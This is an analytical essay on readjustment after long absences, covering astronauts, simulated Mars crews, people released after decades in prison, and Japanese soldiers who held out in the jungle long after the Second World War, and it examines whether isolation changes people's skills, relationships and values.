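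Based on current evidence, a six-month mission probably does little to change how a man ranks his values in the short run. We don't yet know whether space changes people's values over several years, and the memoirs are not enough to answer the question.

### Does more time in space mean more change?

Ihle, Ritsher and Kanas (2006), in *Positive psychological outcomes of spaceflight*, asked 175 astronauts and cosmonauts who had flown at least once how the experience had changed them. They adapted their anonymous questionnaire in part from the growth scale that psychologists later used with Ukrainian winterers. All 39 who returned it had reacted positively to being in space, and the strongest reactions concerned the beauty and fragility of the Earth. They reported changes in behaviour as well as in attitudes.

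More than three quarters of the people who received the questionnaire did not reply. Someone whose marriage broke up after a mission might well decline to fill in a form about the positive effects of being in space, so the unanimous result is weak evidence about astronauts in general.

The astronauts' answers did not vary with the number of missions they had flown or their total time in space. If months of isolation had changed them, those who had spent longest in orbit should have reported the most change. The view from the window, by contrast, is there from the first day. The result suggests that these astronauts were describing the effect of a powerful experience rather than a long absence, although a sample of 39 could easily miss a moderate link with time in space.

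### A crew that did not grow alike

A crew can also grow apart from society at home by forming a small society with its own values, as people at Antarctic stations sometimes seem to do. If the crew members grew more alike, they would all return with the same priorities, which would be unfamiliar to people at home.

Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver (2011), in *Personal values and crew compatibility*, looked for such convergence in six men who spent 105 days of 2009 in sealed chambers in Moscow, simulating a flight to Mars. The crew were four Russians (two of them cosmonauts), a German engineer and a French airline pilot. The researchers worried about groupthink, in which a close-knit group stops voicing disagreement. They measured the men's own values and asked each man how much he thought the crew differed on each value and how much tension those differences caused.

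If anything, the men came to see each other as less alike, and they blamed more and more tension on differences in hedonism, tradition and benevolence. Much of this tension seems to have been about food. The diet was fixed, and two men disliked it so much that they lost a lot of weight, more than ten kilograms by one crew member's account. Around day 45 the organizers gave the two men better meals. They tried to eat them out of sight of their crewmates, who watched with "hungry eyes", in the same crew member's words.

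In interviews afterwards, the men agreed that the crew had split into three pairs. Two of the pairs had fairly distinct values, one stressing hedonism and the other tradition, conformity and benevolence. Nationality didn't decide who became close to whom, and some of the men had little language in common. They seem to have found companions who already resembled them, rather than growing similar as a group. With only six people, though, it isn't hard to find something two friends share once you know who the friends are.

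The crew's average scores for benevolence, achievement and universalism fell over time. Benevolence also fell on the space station. The researchers tested only for a steady rise or fall, without a quadratic term like the one in the later study, so a dip followed by a recovery would have been hard to detect. The results therefore don't show whether the men's concern for others returned after the isolation ended.

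Reports from astronauts on the real station were milder. According to Sandal and Smith, the astronauts thought that differences in their crews over achievement, power and benevolence shrank as the mission went on, then grew again. They reported little tension over values, averaging about 1.5 to 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. But those who saw larger differences reported more tension for seven of the eight values in the questions. The differences may have caused the tension, or people who were already annoyed may have noticed them more readily.

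### Family, fame and the months after

An astronaut whose values are back in their old order can still have a hard time at home. Dan Bursch spent about six months on the space station in 2002 while his wife Roni looked after their three small children and worked part time as a nurse anaesthetist. More than five years later, Bursch told Corley that she still often asked him to switch off NASA's television channel because it reminded her of being alone with the children. This is close to what Schutz described, because she had experienced those months differently from her husband.

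NASA's psychological support staff warn families that roles will have shifted, and advise astronauts not to try to take control as soon as they get home. Bursch, a retired naval officer, compared the return to coming back from a deployment, when you have to find out gradually where you fit in. But Chamitoff's wife, a doctor with three-year-old twins, didn't have time to read every message from NASA, including the slides about his homecoming, and he thought a proper conversation would have prepared her better.

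Strangers also want to meet returning astronauts, a problem few winterers face. Publicity tours often last three months after a short shuttle flight and six months or more after a stay on a station, and they take astronauts away from the families they have just rejoined. Shannon Lucid set an American endurance record on the Russian station Mir in 1996 and then travelled every week for a year, which she called "the worst year of my working life". A trip to the grocery store took three hours because people kept stopping her, and her daughter refused to go to the mall with her.

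When the tours end, many astronauts go through what some call the post-flight low. They have spent years working towards the mission, and now another crew has everyone's attention. Flight surgeons told Corley that this is common and that it passes. It usually begins when their flight duties end, about three months after a shuttle mission and six months after a station mission. NASA's support team held the last of its three scheduled meetings with a station astronaut 30 days after landing, though it remained available afterwards. Sandal and Smith gave their last questionnaire on day ten, too early to pick up a change that began with the low.

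A longer absence didn't always make this harder. Lopez-Alegria felt let down after each of his three shuttle flights, but came back from seven months on the station content and glad to be home. He had had time there to look out of the window, and he felt it had been enough. He also knew it was his last flight, so he may have stopped waiting for the next one. Even so, he said that nothing since had inspired him in the same way.

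Buzz Aldrin, who became the second person to walk on the Moon in July 1969, had a much worse return. In his 1973 memoir *Return to Earth*, written with Wayne Warga, he described the depression that followed and his treatment for it, and he later spoke openly about his alcoholism. Long isolation cannot be the reason, because the Apollo 11 mission lasted only eight days. Aldrin came home to worldwide fame and had no comparable goal left. His experience may have more in common with that of Olympic athletes who fall into a low after the Games, although it is often told as a story about the effects of space.

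Other space travellers have had similar trouble. The psychiatrist Nick Kanas, who also worked on the survey of positive effects, writes in Psychiatric Times' *Psychiatric Issues in Space* that depression, anxiety, alcohol abuse and marital problems after missions have required psychotherapy and medication. He gives no figures. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Safe Passage* (2001), a report on medical care for future missions, experienced astronauts are reluctant to tell NASA's doctors about their symptoms, so official counts may be too low. It's unclear how many astronauts struggle after they return, or whether they do so more often than other people with demanding careers and long absences from home.

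### The cosmonaut whose country disappeared

For most astronauts, home has changed very little by the time they land. Sergei Krikalev is the main exception. He was on Mir in August 1991, when hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow. As the Soviet Union fell apart, the space programme ran short of money and merged two planned crew launches into one, and Krikalev agreed to stay for a second term. He landed in March 1992, about ten months after his launch. The Soviet Union had ceased to exist in December, and Corley notes that Krikalev's home city, Leningrad, had been renamed St Petersburg while he was away.

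NASA flight surgeon J.D. Polk told Corley that cosmonauts came back after the Soviet collapse to invalid passports, a new flag and new street names. These are gaps in knowledge and paperwork, which a person can close fairly quickly. The collapse also brought a new economic system and new ideas about what a citizen owed the state, which could have created a gap in values between Krikalev and the people at home. But he had been away for only a small part of that upheaval, and they were still trying to make sense of it too, so he had less to catch up with.

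Krikalev went on to fly on two American shuttle missions and twice to the International Space Station. Judged by his work, he readjusted very well, partly alongside his country's former rivals. We can't tell from his career what he thought of the new Russia or whether he missed the Soviet Union.

Polk, a doctor who had seen it happen, thought the hardest thing about spaceflight was that "people assume the world won't change while they're gone." Schutz made almost the same claim about the homecomer. Frank Culbertson, who was in orbit on 11 September 2001, saw the smoke over New York each time he passed and knew he would return to a different country. Dan Tani's mother died in a car crash while he was on the station, and he couldn't go home for another two months. Astronauts now decide before launch which kinds of bad news they want to hear in orbit.

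They can make such choices because they are hardly cut off. When Corley wrote, station crews had weekly video conferences with their families, a phone for their free time and, if they wanted, a digital copy of their hometown newspaper every night. Someone with that much contact is unlikely to develop much of a skill gap and has plenty of reminders of what people at home care about. The station results are therefore mainly evidence about living in a confined space with a few colleagues. They can't show what would happen to the values of someone who really lost contact.

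### A year of email only

NASA has tried reducing that contact in simulated Mars missions on the ground. On 31 October 2026, four volunteers walked out of a habitat inside a hangar in Houston where they had lived for 378 days. It measured 158 square metres, and the crew had spent the year there, in Loggins (2026), in *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*,

According to NASA, the crew of its simulated Mars mission lived for 378 days without windows, outside sounds or live calls to family and friends. Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, described it as "living in captivity of our own free will", according to Interaksyon's *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026). Another crew of four had also spent 378 days in isolation at the same site in 2023 and 2024.

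The crew could reach their families only by email, which was delayed as it would be on Mars. Adkison (2026), in *4 volunteers who lived in a Mars simulation for a year*, gives the delay as up to 44 minutes. Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026) reports 44 minutes in each direction, but a radio signal from Mars takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Earth, so 44 minutes is more likely the round-trip time. For two weeks the crew had no contact at all, to simulate the period when the Sun is between Earth and Mars.

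Even this crew was not very isolated compared with a holdout. James Spicer, the flight engineer, received more than 4,000 emails, or about eleven a day. The commander, Ross Elder, joked that the crew's knowledge of current events might be "a bit time-delayed". They had missed a crewed flight around the Moon and the president's visit to the space centre, less than a mile from their hangar.

It is too early to know how the four are readjusting. After reuniting with their families, they went straight into two weeks of tests and debriefings, which will record their first reactions. If they go through a low like the one station astronauts describe, it may not begin until spring 2027.

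## What do people released after decades in prison have to relearn?

Someone who was in prison from 1995 to 2023 missed the spread of smartphones and social media, and often the funerals of both parents. Long imprisonment is also far more common than other kinds of long isolation. Nearly one in five people in American prisons has already served at least ten years (Budd and Pearce, *Learning life all over again*, 2026).

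Researchers interviewed 33 people who had served between 20 and 43 years in California, Colorado, Louisiana, Nevada, New York and Oregon, or in federal prisons on a sentence from Washington, DC. On average, they had entered prison at 23 and left at 50. They had been home for between three and 42 months when interviewed, with an average of 19.

### Thirty-three people on a ladder

Budd and Pearce asked each person to place their life that day on a ladder from step 0, the worst possible life, to step 10, the best. They classed 15 of the 33 people (45%) as "thriving" (step 7 or above), 11 (33%) as "surviving" (step 5 or 6) and seven (21%) as "suffering" (below step 5).

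Almost half were already thriving, but these 33 people were probably better placed than most. The publisher, The Sentencing Project, campaigns for shorter sentences and wants a 20-year limit in nearly all cases. It found participants through its own contacts and a network of lawyers and advocates who help prisoners win early release. Someone who sleeps in a shelter and has lost touch with every helper is unlikely to see an invitation sent that way. Of the participants, 82% had jobs. Most had fairly strong support from family or friends, and many of them said this was unusual.

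A rating on the life-satisfaction ladder is hard to interpret when it comes from someone who has spent 28 years in a cell. Each person decides what the worst possible life at the bottom of the ladder is, and someone who has been in prison that long may picture it more clearly than most people. Step 7 might therefore not mean the same thing to a former prisoner as to a neighbour who has never been in prison.

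The publisher's aims could also have made the findings too negative. The interviewers asked about waiting lists for prison classes, missing documents and trouble with parole, all of which the organization wants to change. The study is therefore better evidence of which obstacles people face than of how many overcome them.

### Phones, clothes and strangers

The participants talked about technology more than any other obstacle. They had to learn to use smartphones, apps, bank cards, touchless payment and online forms, mostly without any practice, because prisons had kept these things from them. One participant from Louisiana called the computers in prison "ancient dinosaurs". Another, in Colorado, was refused a class in basic office software. The online forms matter most, since people now need them to sign up for medical care and other services.

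The size of this skill gap depends on which years a person missed as well as how many. Orla Bewley, who tells her story in the student workbook *Second Chances Beyond A Life Sentence*, was in prison for only about ten years. She owned a state-of-the-art flip phone when she went in, but when her parents picked her up, she couldn't identify the smartphone in her father's hand. Someone released in 1985 after ten years in prison would have had much less to learn.

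Everyday choices can be harder than the devices. A prison decides when people get up, what they eat and what they wear. Some enjoy making these decisions again, like the person in the same workbook who was released from a life sentence and will wear pink shoes just for the colour. Others find choosing a strain. A therapist quoted in *Mental and Physical Health Problems as Conditions of Ex-Prisoner Re-Entry* described a "prison sickness", in which people under constant supervision learn to be passive, feel helpless once they are out and may even begin to miss prison. In *The Psychological Impact of Incarceration* (2001), the psychologist Craig Haney described how many prisoners have to change to survive in prison. Waiting for permission, for instance, is a useful habit there that people have to unlearn after release. People can lose the habit of choosing in less time and without guards, as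 Kumar did when he struggled with a coffee menu after nine months in Antarctica.

Released prisoners also find other people's behavior harder to understand. After serving 25 years, Barry Hughes thought everybody was crazy because they seemed to be talking to themselves, when they were actually on the phone. Once he knew that, he was still surprised, though less so, that people now hold private conversations in public. Another released lifer, who knew what a phone was, asked why everyone was looking at one when they could be talking to each other. He may have misunderstood what they were doing, or he may have understood it and disliked it. Only the dislike would be a difference in values, and many people who have never been to prison share it.

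Some reactions to strangers are physical. In *Beliefs about mental health in incarcerated males*, prisoners on temporary leave said they believed everyone was watching them. They sweated and trembled, their hearts pounded, and they panicked where they couldn't get away. They were surprised by how strong these reactions were. This may help explain why some of Budd and Pearce's participants wished prison had let them practice being around large crowds and people of the opposite sex, as well as giving them lessons in banking and computers.

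### Families who had stopped waiting

Schutz's soldier came home to people who had kept a place for him in their lives, but many long-term prisoners come home to people who, understandably, stopped doing so years ago. *I Don't Know You No More, and You Don't Know Me* (Bolden, Aiello and Colby, 2026) studied 92 people in Louisiana, 67 of whom had been serving life without parole, which means with no prospect of supervised early release. Most of the others had sentences so long that they could also expect to die in prison, so their families had not expected them back. They got out because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2012 and 2016 against mandatory life sentences without parole for people who were under 18 at the time of the crime, and because Louisiana later gave some older offenders a chance of release too.

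Forty-two of the 92 people in the sample said that relatives who had supported them had died, and 18 of these said that almost their whole family had died. At least 34 described relatives drifting away, sometimes because the parent who had made everyone write letters had died. Thirteen said that all or most of their relatives had rejected them. These groups overlap. About a third of the sample had little or no contact with family, and most of those who still had contact received a joyful welcome.

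Some prisoners had ended contact themselves. Jeffrey, who served 45 years, had told his relatives to forget him, "Because I'm dead, you know?" He thought this would spare them pain, which was reasonable since nobody expected his release. Four months after he got out, he told his sister that they would have to learn each other all over again.

One man went to prison at 15 for killing both his parents. When a court reconsidered his sentence 25 years later, his brother came to oppose his release and sat right behind him, but neither recognized the other. They began to talk after that, and the brother visited him in prison. Since his release, they have spent some holidays together, though living together was never an option.

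On Schutz's account, a man who expects nothing should at least escape disappointment. Bolden and colleagues didn't test this, but some people in their study were plainly hurt that their relatives hardly ever wrote, even though these participants understood why.

Expectations mattered to a man whom Budd and Pearce call Karl Williams. He was born in Jamaica but grew up in New York, and he spent 28 years preparing to return to New York. Then he had a few days to choose between deportation and possibly staying in prison until 2031, and he chose deportation. In Jamaica he had little time to arrange anything with his relatives and didn't know how to use a mobile phone, and a landlady turned him out after learning he was a deportee. He said he would have been much better prepared if someone had told him in 1994 where he would end up.

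Returning to a family also means taking up a role in it. A woman interviewed by Budd and Pearce described returning to a home where someone else had managed the finances for years. Astronauts' families face a milder version of this problem. Relationships with children are harder still, because the children have grown up. For *Post-Release Success among Paroled Lifers*, Liem and Garcin (2014) interviewed 64 men who had received life sentences for homicide in the Boston area and had later left prison. One had moved in with a daughter who called him a "telephone father". They were both uncomfortable, and when he left to live with his girlfriend, the daughter felt abandoned a second time.

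Relatives may also still have the crime in mind. One man told Liem and Garcin that his family didn't trust him until his second or third year out, after they had seen him live differently. Regaining their trust didn't require him to learn a skill, and he may have shared their values from the day he got out, but they had no way of knowing that yet.

People imprisoned as teenagers may leave their closest relationships behind when they are released. *Thicker than blood* (Bennett, Henson and Martinez, 2025) draws on interviews with released "juvenile lifers", aged 53 on average, who had received life without parole for crimes committed before they turned 18. According to the University of Cincinnati's summary of the research, *Study* (2025), they had lost touch with people outside and formed something like families with other prisoners. After release they grieved for those friends while relatives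 expected them to move on. Many states also forbid people with felony records from associating with each other, so parole officers can punish them for seeing the people who understand them best.

### Work, money and the parole officer

Much of the difficulty of this kind of return comes from a lack of money and documents, and has little to do with having been away. Budd and Pearce's participants had typically earned between 8 and 95 cents an hour in prison. Fifteen of the 33 received no "gate money", the sum that some prisons hand out on release, and the rest got between $32 and $200. (The summary of their report gives the share who got nothing as more than half, which doesn't match the report's count.) One New Yorker had been home for five months and was still waiting for a birth certificate, which they needed to get a Social Security card. Without the card, they couldn't get a bank account,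 a job with a proper payslip or a home of their own.

The worst case in the report is that of Evan Smith, also a pseudonym, who left a New York prison at 64 after 42 years. He used a wheelchair and had not had a visitor since 1996. A prison van took him to his parole appointment, but by then the social services office that was supposed to house him had closed, and the staff left him on the street. Volunteers found him a bed for the night. Nothing he could have learned in prison would have solved the problem of the closed office, but he had no one to call partly because his family had died while he was in prison.

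Parole adds restrictions that no astronaut or winterer faces. Of the 33 people Budd and Pearce spoke to, 28 were under supervision, and one 62-year-old was due to remain so until the age of 102. One parole officer wouldn't let a New Yorker leave the state to visit family. Another participant kept missing work trips because permission took 30 days. A man in Massachusetts told Liem and Garcin that his parole officer had forbidden him to work for his brother at $300 a day, and then to take a job he found the next day at a scrap-metal yard. Liem's later book, *After Life Imprisonment*, gives more cases like these. According to a review in New York Journal of Books, she believes that parole in practice controls people more than it helps them.

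Employers are wary of a criminal record. Liem and Garcin found that released lifers mostly worked in construction, where union jobs required no record check, or in counselling, where their past was an advantage. Their study compared 28 men who were free with 36 who had gone back to prison for a new crime or for breaking parole rules.

| After release | Free (28 men) | Back in prison (36 men) |
|---|---|---|
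| Worked as a counsellor or similar | 13 | 3 |
| Did manual work | 8 | 27 |
| Married or in a committed relationship | 10 | 18 |
| Had children | 16 | 18 |

Research on people who serve short sentences often finds that a partner, a child or a job helps them stay out of trouble. None of these 64 men gave a partner or fatherhood as a reason for staying out. Several blamed a relationship for their return to prison, usually one they had rushed into while playing "catch-up". Liem and Garcin concluded that self-efficacy, a person's belief that he can handle the situations he faces, mattered most.

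That conclusion needs some caution, because a man who is back in a cell has good reason to feel that he doesn't control his life. His lack of confidence could be a result of his return to prison. In the counselling figures, part of the difference between 13 and three may come from how the men were chosen. The researchers found the free men through organizations that help former prisoners, where a former prisoner might work as a counsellor, while the prison service picked the others.

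Some financial damage comes from the absence itself. A 63-year-old in the Boston study was starting a career at the age when others retire. A participant in Colorado, who had served 28 years, will never have enough contributions for Social Security and felt like "an 18-year-old, financially". Policy is partly responsible for this damage too, since prisons could pay ordinary wages and pension contributions.

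Studies of people who were wrongly convicted help separate the effects of imprisonment from those of guilt and parole, because a court that clears them normally ends their supervision too. The British psychiatrist Adrian Grounds studied such people, and *Psychological impact of being wrongfully accused of criminal offences*, a systematic review, summarizes his findings. In the first weeks they struggled with ordinary tasks, felt humiliated by this and ashamed to ask for help. Many couldn't find a direction in life or fit back into their families, and had trouble adapting to changes in the culture. Grounds called them "dislocated in time" because they still felt the age they had been when they went to prison, although everyone around them had grown older.

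Released lifers make very similar complaints, so neither parole nor a criminal past can be the whole explanation. Unlike most lifers, wrongly convicted people have suffered a serious injustice by the state, and anger about it could make it harder to settle. But anger wouldn't make a man feel 25 when he is 45, which more likely comes from the years he lost.

### Is there a post-incarceration syndrome?

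Some clinicians think long imprisonment causes a recognizable disorder. Terence Gorski, an addiction specialist, proposed the name "post-incarceration syndrome" in 2001, according to GBH's *Why people leave prison more broken than when they entered* (2023). He described it as a mixture of post-traumatic stress disorder, institutionalized habits, antisocial traits, problems caused by a lack of social and sensory stimulation, and substance use. The American Psychiatric Association didn't recognize the diagnosis in 2023. A team at the University of Cincinnati has since been developing a checklist of symptoms, including distrust of others, difficulty with decisions and always sitting with one's back to the wall (Medical Xpress, 2024).

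The main study of people sentenced to life is by Marieke Liem and the criminologist Maarten Kunst. Prison Insider's *How prison changes people* reports that they interviewed 25 people in Boston, two of them women, who had served 19 years on average. Besides symptoms of post-traumatic stress, the former prisoners described institutionalized personality traits, disorientation around people and sensations, and a feeling of not belonging, which Liem calls "temporal alienation" in *After Life Imprisonment*. Liem and Kunst suggested that together these form a distinct subtype of post-traumatic stress disorder.

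Their version improves on Gorski's list by leaving out antisocial traits and substance use. Many people had both before they went to prison, and either can help put someone there, so it is odd to count them as results of imprisonment. *Neither mad nor bad?*, a study of how psychiatrists classify former prisoners, adds that prisoners often have little choice but to be suspicious, aggressive and comfortable with deceit, and that a clinician who meets them later may mistake these adaptations for permanent personality traits.

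Interviews with 25 people can't establish a new disorder. The interviews had no comparison group, such as men from the same neighborhoods who had never been imprisoned. Trauma from before prison could explain some of the symptoms, and many of Budd and Pearce's participants described childhoods with violence, abuse or the death of a parent. Having committed the crime may also cause lasting distress.

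The feeling of not belonging is the symptom most relevant to the study of reentry, but it is also the one least clearly a symptom. In Leiden University's *Life after a life sentence* (2016), Liem says that many former prisoners feel they are no longer part of daily life, and adds that "you can't really disagree with them". They have missed the years in which others found partners, raised children and built careers. The feeling is painful, but because it matches their situation, it isn't obviously an illness, and a job or an invitation to dinner might help more than treatment.

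We also can't learn much about people's values from the syndrome. A man who sits with his back to the wall has learned to expect danger, but he can care about the same things as the person sitting opposite him. Researchers looking for changes in prisoners' values have usually started from a different idea.

### Do prisoners adopt the values of prison?

The American sociologist Donald Clemmer introduced the word "prisonization" in 1940 for the process by which prisoners take on the customs and norms of the prison. Researchers call the best-known of these norms the inmate code. According to *Incarceration as a catalyst for worsening health*, a review of research on prisoners' health, the code includes not reporting violations and not appearing weak, and such attitudes can persist after release and lead to confrontations. Clemmer's idea implies that prisoners' norms move further from those outside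 the longer they stay, so people released after 30 years should have very different values from those around them.

Stanton Wheeler, another American sociologist, tested this in *Socialization in Correctional Communities* (1961). He gave men in a Washington state reformatory short stories about prison life, such as one about a prisoner who hides smuggled money for a friend, and asked whether they approved of what the prisoner did. He then compared their answers with those of the staff, whom he took to represent conventional norms. When he sorted the men by time served, those who had been there longer agreed with the staff less, which fitted Clemmer's idea. But he also sorted them by how close they were to the beginning or end of their stay. Men in their first six months and men with less than six months left agreed with the staff fairly often, while the men in between agreed much less.

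Wheeler's explanation was that prisoners begin to think about the people they will soon live among and adjust to them in advance. If so, researchers who study prisoners in the middle of their sentences will overestimate the gap in values that remains at release. The pattern resembles the mid-mission dip in benevolence on the space station.

Sandal and Smith questioned the same astronauts repeatedly, but Wheeler questioned different prisoners once each, so he did not observe any individual prisoner changing. A man with a one-year sentence goes straight from the early group to the late one, so the middle group contained only people with longer sentences. They had probably committed more serious crimes and may have disagreed with the staff from the start. Men about to leave also had a motive to give answers the staff would like.

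Later studies gave mixed results. Garabedian (1963) found a similar curve in a maximum-security prison in the same state, though the pattern varied with a man's role among the prisoners. Atchley and McCabe (1968) repeated Wheeler's study in a federal reformatory and found neither the curve nor a steady decline with time served. Wheeler later looked for the curve in Scandinavian prisons and didn't find it either. The curve is probably specific to some prisons rather than a general response to confinement.

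Even where the curve exists, it may not apply to lifers. The men in Wheeler's reformatory were young, and most would be out within a few years. Someone serving life without parole has no final six months in which to prepare for release. Many of the people in Bolden and colleagues' study assumed for decades that they would die in prison. If Wheeler's explanation is right, such people have no reason to start adjusting until a court gives them a reason to expect release. Others had adjusted long before. Several of Budd and Pearce's participants ran self-help groups for other prisoners, which does not fit the inmate code. One of them, who was serving at least sixty-two and a half years, had decided that if they couldn't go home, they could at least prepare the men who would.

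### Why so few lifers reoffend

Few people released after decades in prison seem to break the law again, which suggests that they don't keep the norms of prison. In a 2020 study that Bolden and colleagues cite, Daftary-Kapur and Zottoli followed juvenile lifers in Philadelphia after the Supreme Court's rulings. The 174 who had left prison had been out for 21 months on average. Police had rearrested six of them (3.4%), and courts had convicted two (1.1%), one of robbery and one of contempt. For comparison, the researchers cited an estimate that about 30% of people released after a homicide conviction nationwide are rearrested within two years.

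Reoffending rates depend on what a study counts. The Sentencing Project's *A New Lease on Life* (2021) says loose definitions of "recidivism" lead to wrong estimates of reoffending, since the word can cover an arrest, a conviction or a missed appointment with a parole officer. In Liem and Garcin's study, 36 of the 64 men were back in prison, but that proportion isn't a reoffending rate because the researchers deliberately looked for men who had gone back.

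The Philadelphia figures cover only 21 months and include so few arrests that the true rate could easily be twice or half as high, though even double the rate would be low. *Incarcerated as a child, reentering as an adult* (2025), a study of juvenile lifers' needs, also describes them as low-risk and questions whether keeping them on parole for life does much for public safety.

Age explains much of the lifers' low reoffending rate. They committed their crimes as teenagers, and most were middle-aged when they were released. Few people commit robbery at fifty, whether or not they have been in prison. The national estimate includes many younger people, so comparing the lifers with it exaggerates how unusual they are. It would be more useful to compare them with other men of the same age from the same neighbourhoods.

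Selection also matters, because parole boards try to release only the people they consider safe, and a prisoner who still lived by the inmate code would have trouble persuading them. The Philadelphia group was less selected than most, since the Supreme Court's ruling covered everyone with a mandatory sentence of this kind. But only 174 of the 269 people who had been resentenced there by the time of the study were out, so some selection remained. Those released also knew that a new crime could send them back for the rest of their lives, which is a strong reason to obey the law even for someone who sees nothing wrong with breaking it.

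Low reoffending among people released after decades in prison is good for public safety, but it is weak evidence that they share the values of the people around them. It does make it unlikely that many of them are still willing to rob or hurt people for gain. It doesn't show how they rank tradition, security or success, which law-abiding neighbours often disagree about.

Released lifers' accounts of themselves suggest that they have changed for the better, but it is hard to know how much weight to give these accounts. Nearly all the men in Liem and Garcin's study, including men who had gone back to prison, said they had left an old, criminal self behind there, so the story doesn't show who would succeed after release. Prisoners also learn to tell this story to parole boards, which want to hear it. Liem and Garcin don't treat it as merely a performance, because many of the men had joined prison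 courses only to improve their chances of parole and then found that the courses affected them.

Their behaviour is somewhat better evidence. All 33 of Budd and Pearce's participants wanted to give something back, and many were already helping other former prisoners or young people at risk. John Johnson, who tells his story in the student workbook, killed a woman when he crashed into her car while fleeing the police. He served 34 years and got out with the help of the victim's sister. He now visits the sister's husband, who is paralysed, once or twice a month and takes him to the cinema, which no parole board requires. Work as a counsellor is harder to interpret, because it is also one of the few careers in which a murder conviction doesn't count against an applicant.

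None of these studies gave released lifers a values questionnaire, so we don't know whether their priorities differ from those of other people their age. One New Yorker in Budd and Pearce's study said that what motivated them at 23 no longer did at 55, when they mainly wanted to be there for their mother, who they said had done every day of the 29 years with them. Prison may have caused that change, or it may have come with age, as it does for many people who spend those years outside prison. One way to find out would be to compare former prisoners with siblings who never went to prison, in families where they are still alive and in touch.

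## What happened to the Japanese soldiers who came home decades after the war?

The Japanese holdouts knew far less about what had happened at home than most released prisoners do. According to Mike Dash History's *Final straggler*, more than 120 turned up on islands in Indonesia and the Pacific between 1947 and 1974. All but three seem to have come out by 1960. Those three, Shoichi Yokoi, Hiroo Onoda and Teruo Nakamura, had been away longest and have been written about most.

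### The Japan they came back to

Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender on 15 August 1945. The Allies disarmed the country and occupied it until 1952. The emperor, whom his soldiers had learned to revere as a god, became the symbol of a democratic state under a new constitution that took effect in May 1947. By the early 1970s, Japan was the world's second-largest car maker, prices were about 300 times their prewar level, and half the population had been born after the war.

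*Private Yokoi's War and Life on Guam, 1944–1972* (Hatashin, 2009) quotes the War Ministry's 1941 code of conduct, which told soldiers not to stay alive and suffer the shame of becoming prisoners. The code wasn't law, but conscripts believed that courts martial would enforce it and that neighbours would shame their families. By 1972 Japan had repealed the army's criminal law, and returning soldiers did not face courts martial.

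According to Tokyo Weekender, Yokoi had never watched television or heard of jet aircraft, the atomic bombs or the Moon landing. He quickly worked out some of what had changed. Two days after he came out of the jungle, an official gave him 100,000 yen in ten notes. Yokoi remarked that the largest note used to be 100 yen, so money must have lost much of its value.

### How Onoda explained the evidence away

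Onoda was a 22-year-old intelligence officer when he landed on Lubang, a small Philippine island, in December 1944. His superiors had ordered him to wage guerrilla war and forbidden him to kill himself. One of them promised that the army would come back for him, however many years it took. By early 1946 he had three companions left. Yuichi Akatsu gave himself up in 1949, a patrol shot Shoichi Shimada in 1954, and Kinshichi Kozuka died in a gunfight with the police in 1972.

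The soldiers had plenty of information about the end of the war. History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda* and Today I Found Out's *A Japanese Soldier Who Continued Fighting WWII* describe how the men responded to the first leaflets, and the historian Barnett covers the later years.

| What reached the group | How they explained it |
|---|---|
| A leaflet announcing the surrender, October 1945 | It was a fake |
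| A leaflet with a surrender order from General Yamashita | The wording implied that Japan had lost, which was impossible, so it was a trick |
| Newspapers, letters and family photographs, and Onoda's brother speaking through a loudspeaker | It was an elaborate American ruse, and the enemy must be getting desperate |
| Radio news of Japan's prosperity, from about 1958 | It was true, and showed that Japan was winning |
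| News of American setbacks in Vietnam | It was true, and showed that the enemy was doing badly |

All of these explanations assume that Japan could not lose. Evidence can't persuade someone who is certain of that, because any other explanation, however strained, will seem more likely than defeat. The men did believe the radio, but they wrongly concluded from Japan's wealth that it had not lost the war, because they thought a defeated country would not be rich.

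Their suspicion was more reasonable than it looks now. Onoda had trained for covert warfare, and an enemy might well have forged a leaflet in 1945. Armed patrols were also hunting the group, largely because it kept raiding farms and shooting at people. The men took these patrols as further evidence that the war was still on.

In February 1974 Norio Suzuki, a 24-year-old college dropout, went to Lubang to look for Onoda and met him at the edge of the forest. Suzuki told him the war was over and asked him to come home. Onoda was angry that a stranger thought a simple statement would be enough, and said he would surrender only on orders from his old chain of command. Suzuki returned to Japan with photographs and found Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had given Onoda his assignment in 1944. In March Taniguchi went to Lubang and ordered Onoda to lay down his arms, and he did. Until then, according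 to Nippon.com's *March 12, 1974*, Onoda had not accepted that Japan had lost.

Onoda had already rejected a general's order, printed on a leaflet, and his own brother's voice in the distance. The general had the authority to release him, but anyone could have printed the leaflet, and his brother had no such authority. Taniguchi did, and he was standing where Onoda could see who he was. Obeying him also required less of Onoda, because Taniguchi would bear the responsibility. To act on the leaflet, Onoda would have had to decide for himself that his duty was over, and he would have been a deserter if he was wrong.

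But Onoda might have refused the same order in 1960, when Kozuka was still alive. After Kozuka died, Onoda was alone and found it much harder to survive.

The other holdouts seem to have stayed hidden more out of fear. Smithsonian magazine's *The Japanese WWII Soldier Who Refused to Surrender for 27 Years* reports that Yokoi thought the leaflets he found were American propaganda. According to Mike Dash History, however, he had known since 1952 that the war was over, and stayed hidden because he expected Japan to try him as a deserter. Nakamura and two earlier returnees from Guam, Masashi Ito and Bunzo Minagawa, thought they would be executed.

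Yokoi was still afraid after he returned to Japan. At his first press conferences, he assumed army information officers were in the audience. He wrote in his memoir that he stopped fearing execution only on 1 April 1972, two months after he landed, when his Tokyo hospital moved him to an ordinary room and left just one guard at the door.

### Two men who came back in 1960

Ito and Minagawa hid on Guam for 16 years. In May 1960 Minagawa disappeared during a boar hunt. He came back two days later, washed and shaved, with American soldiers and an interpreter. Like Onoda, Ito surrendered after someone he knew came to him in person.

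Thousands of people cheered the two men at the airport in Japan. Barnett writes that Ito found it hard to adjust, and that unfamiliar noises kept him awake and on guard at night. He had daydreamed about women for years, but when one showed interest in him, he turned her down because he couldn't bear so much talk. Barnett puts this down to his inexperience with women, but Ito had spoken rarely and only in whispers for 16 years, so he might have found anybody's conversation tiring.

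Much less is known about Minagawa. The men who caught Yokoi in 1972 told him that Minagawa had become rich in Japan, though they may only have wanted to calm a terrified man. Two days later Ito and Minagawa flew to Guam to see Yokoi, who was relieved to see familiar faces. Both visitors had evidently recovered enough to return to the island where they had been hunted and help someone else.

They were away a little over half as long as Yokoi, and Japan had changed less by 1960 than by 1972. Both differences should have made their return easier, but too little is known about their later lives to confirm it. Ito had some of the same troubles as Yokoi, at least in the first months.

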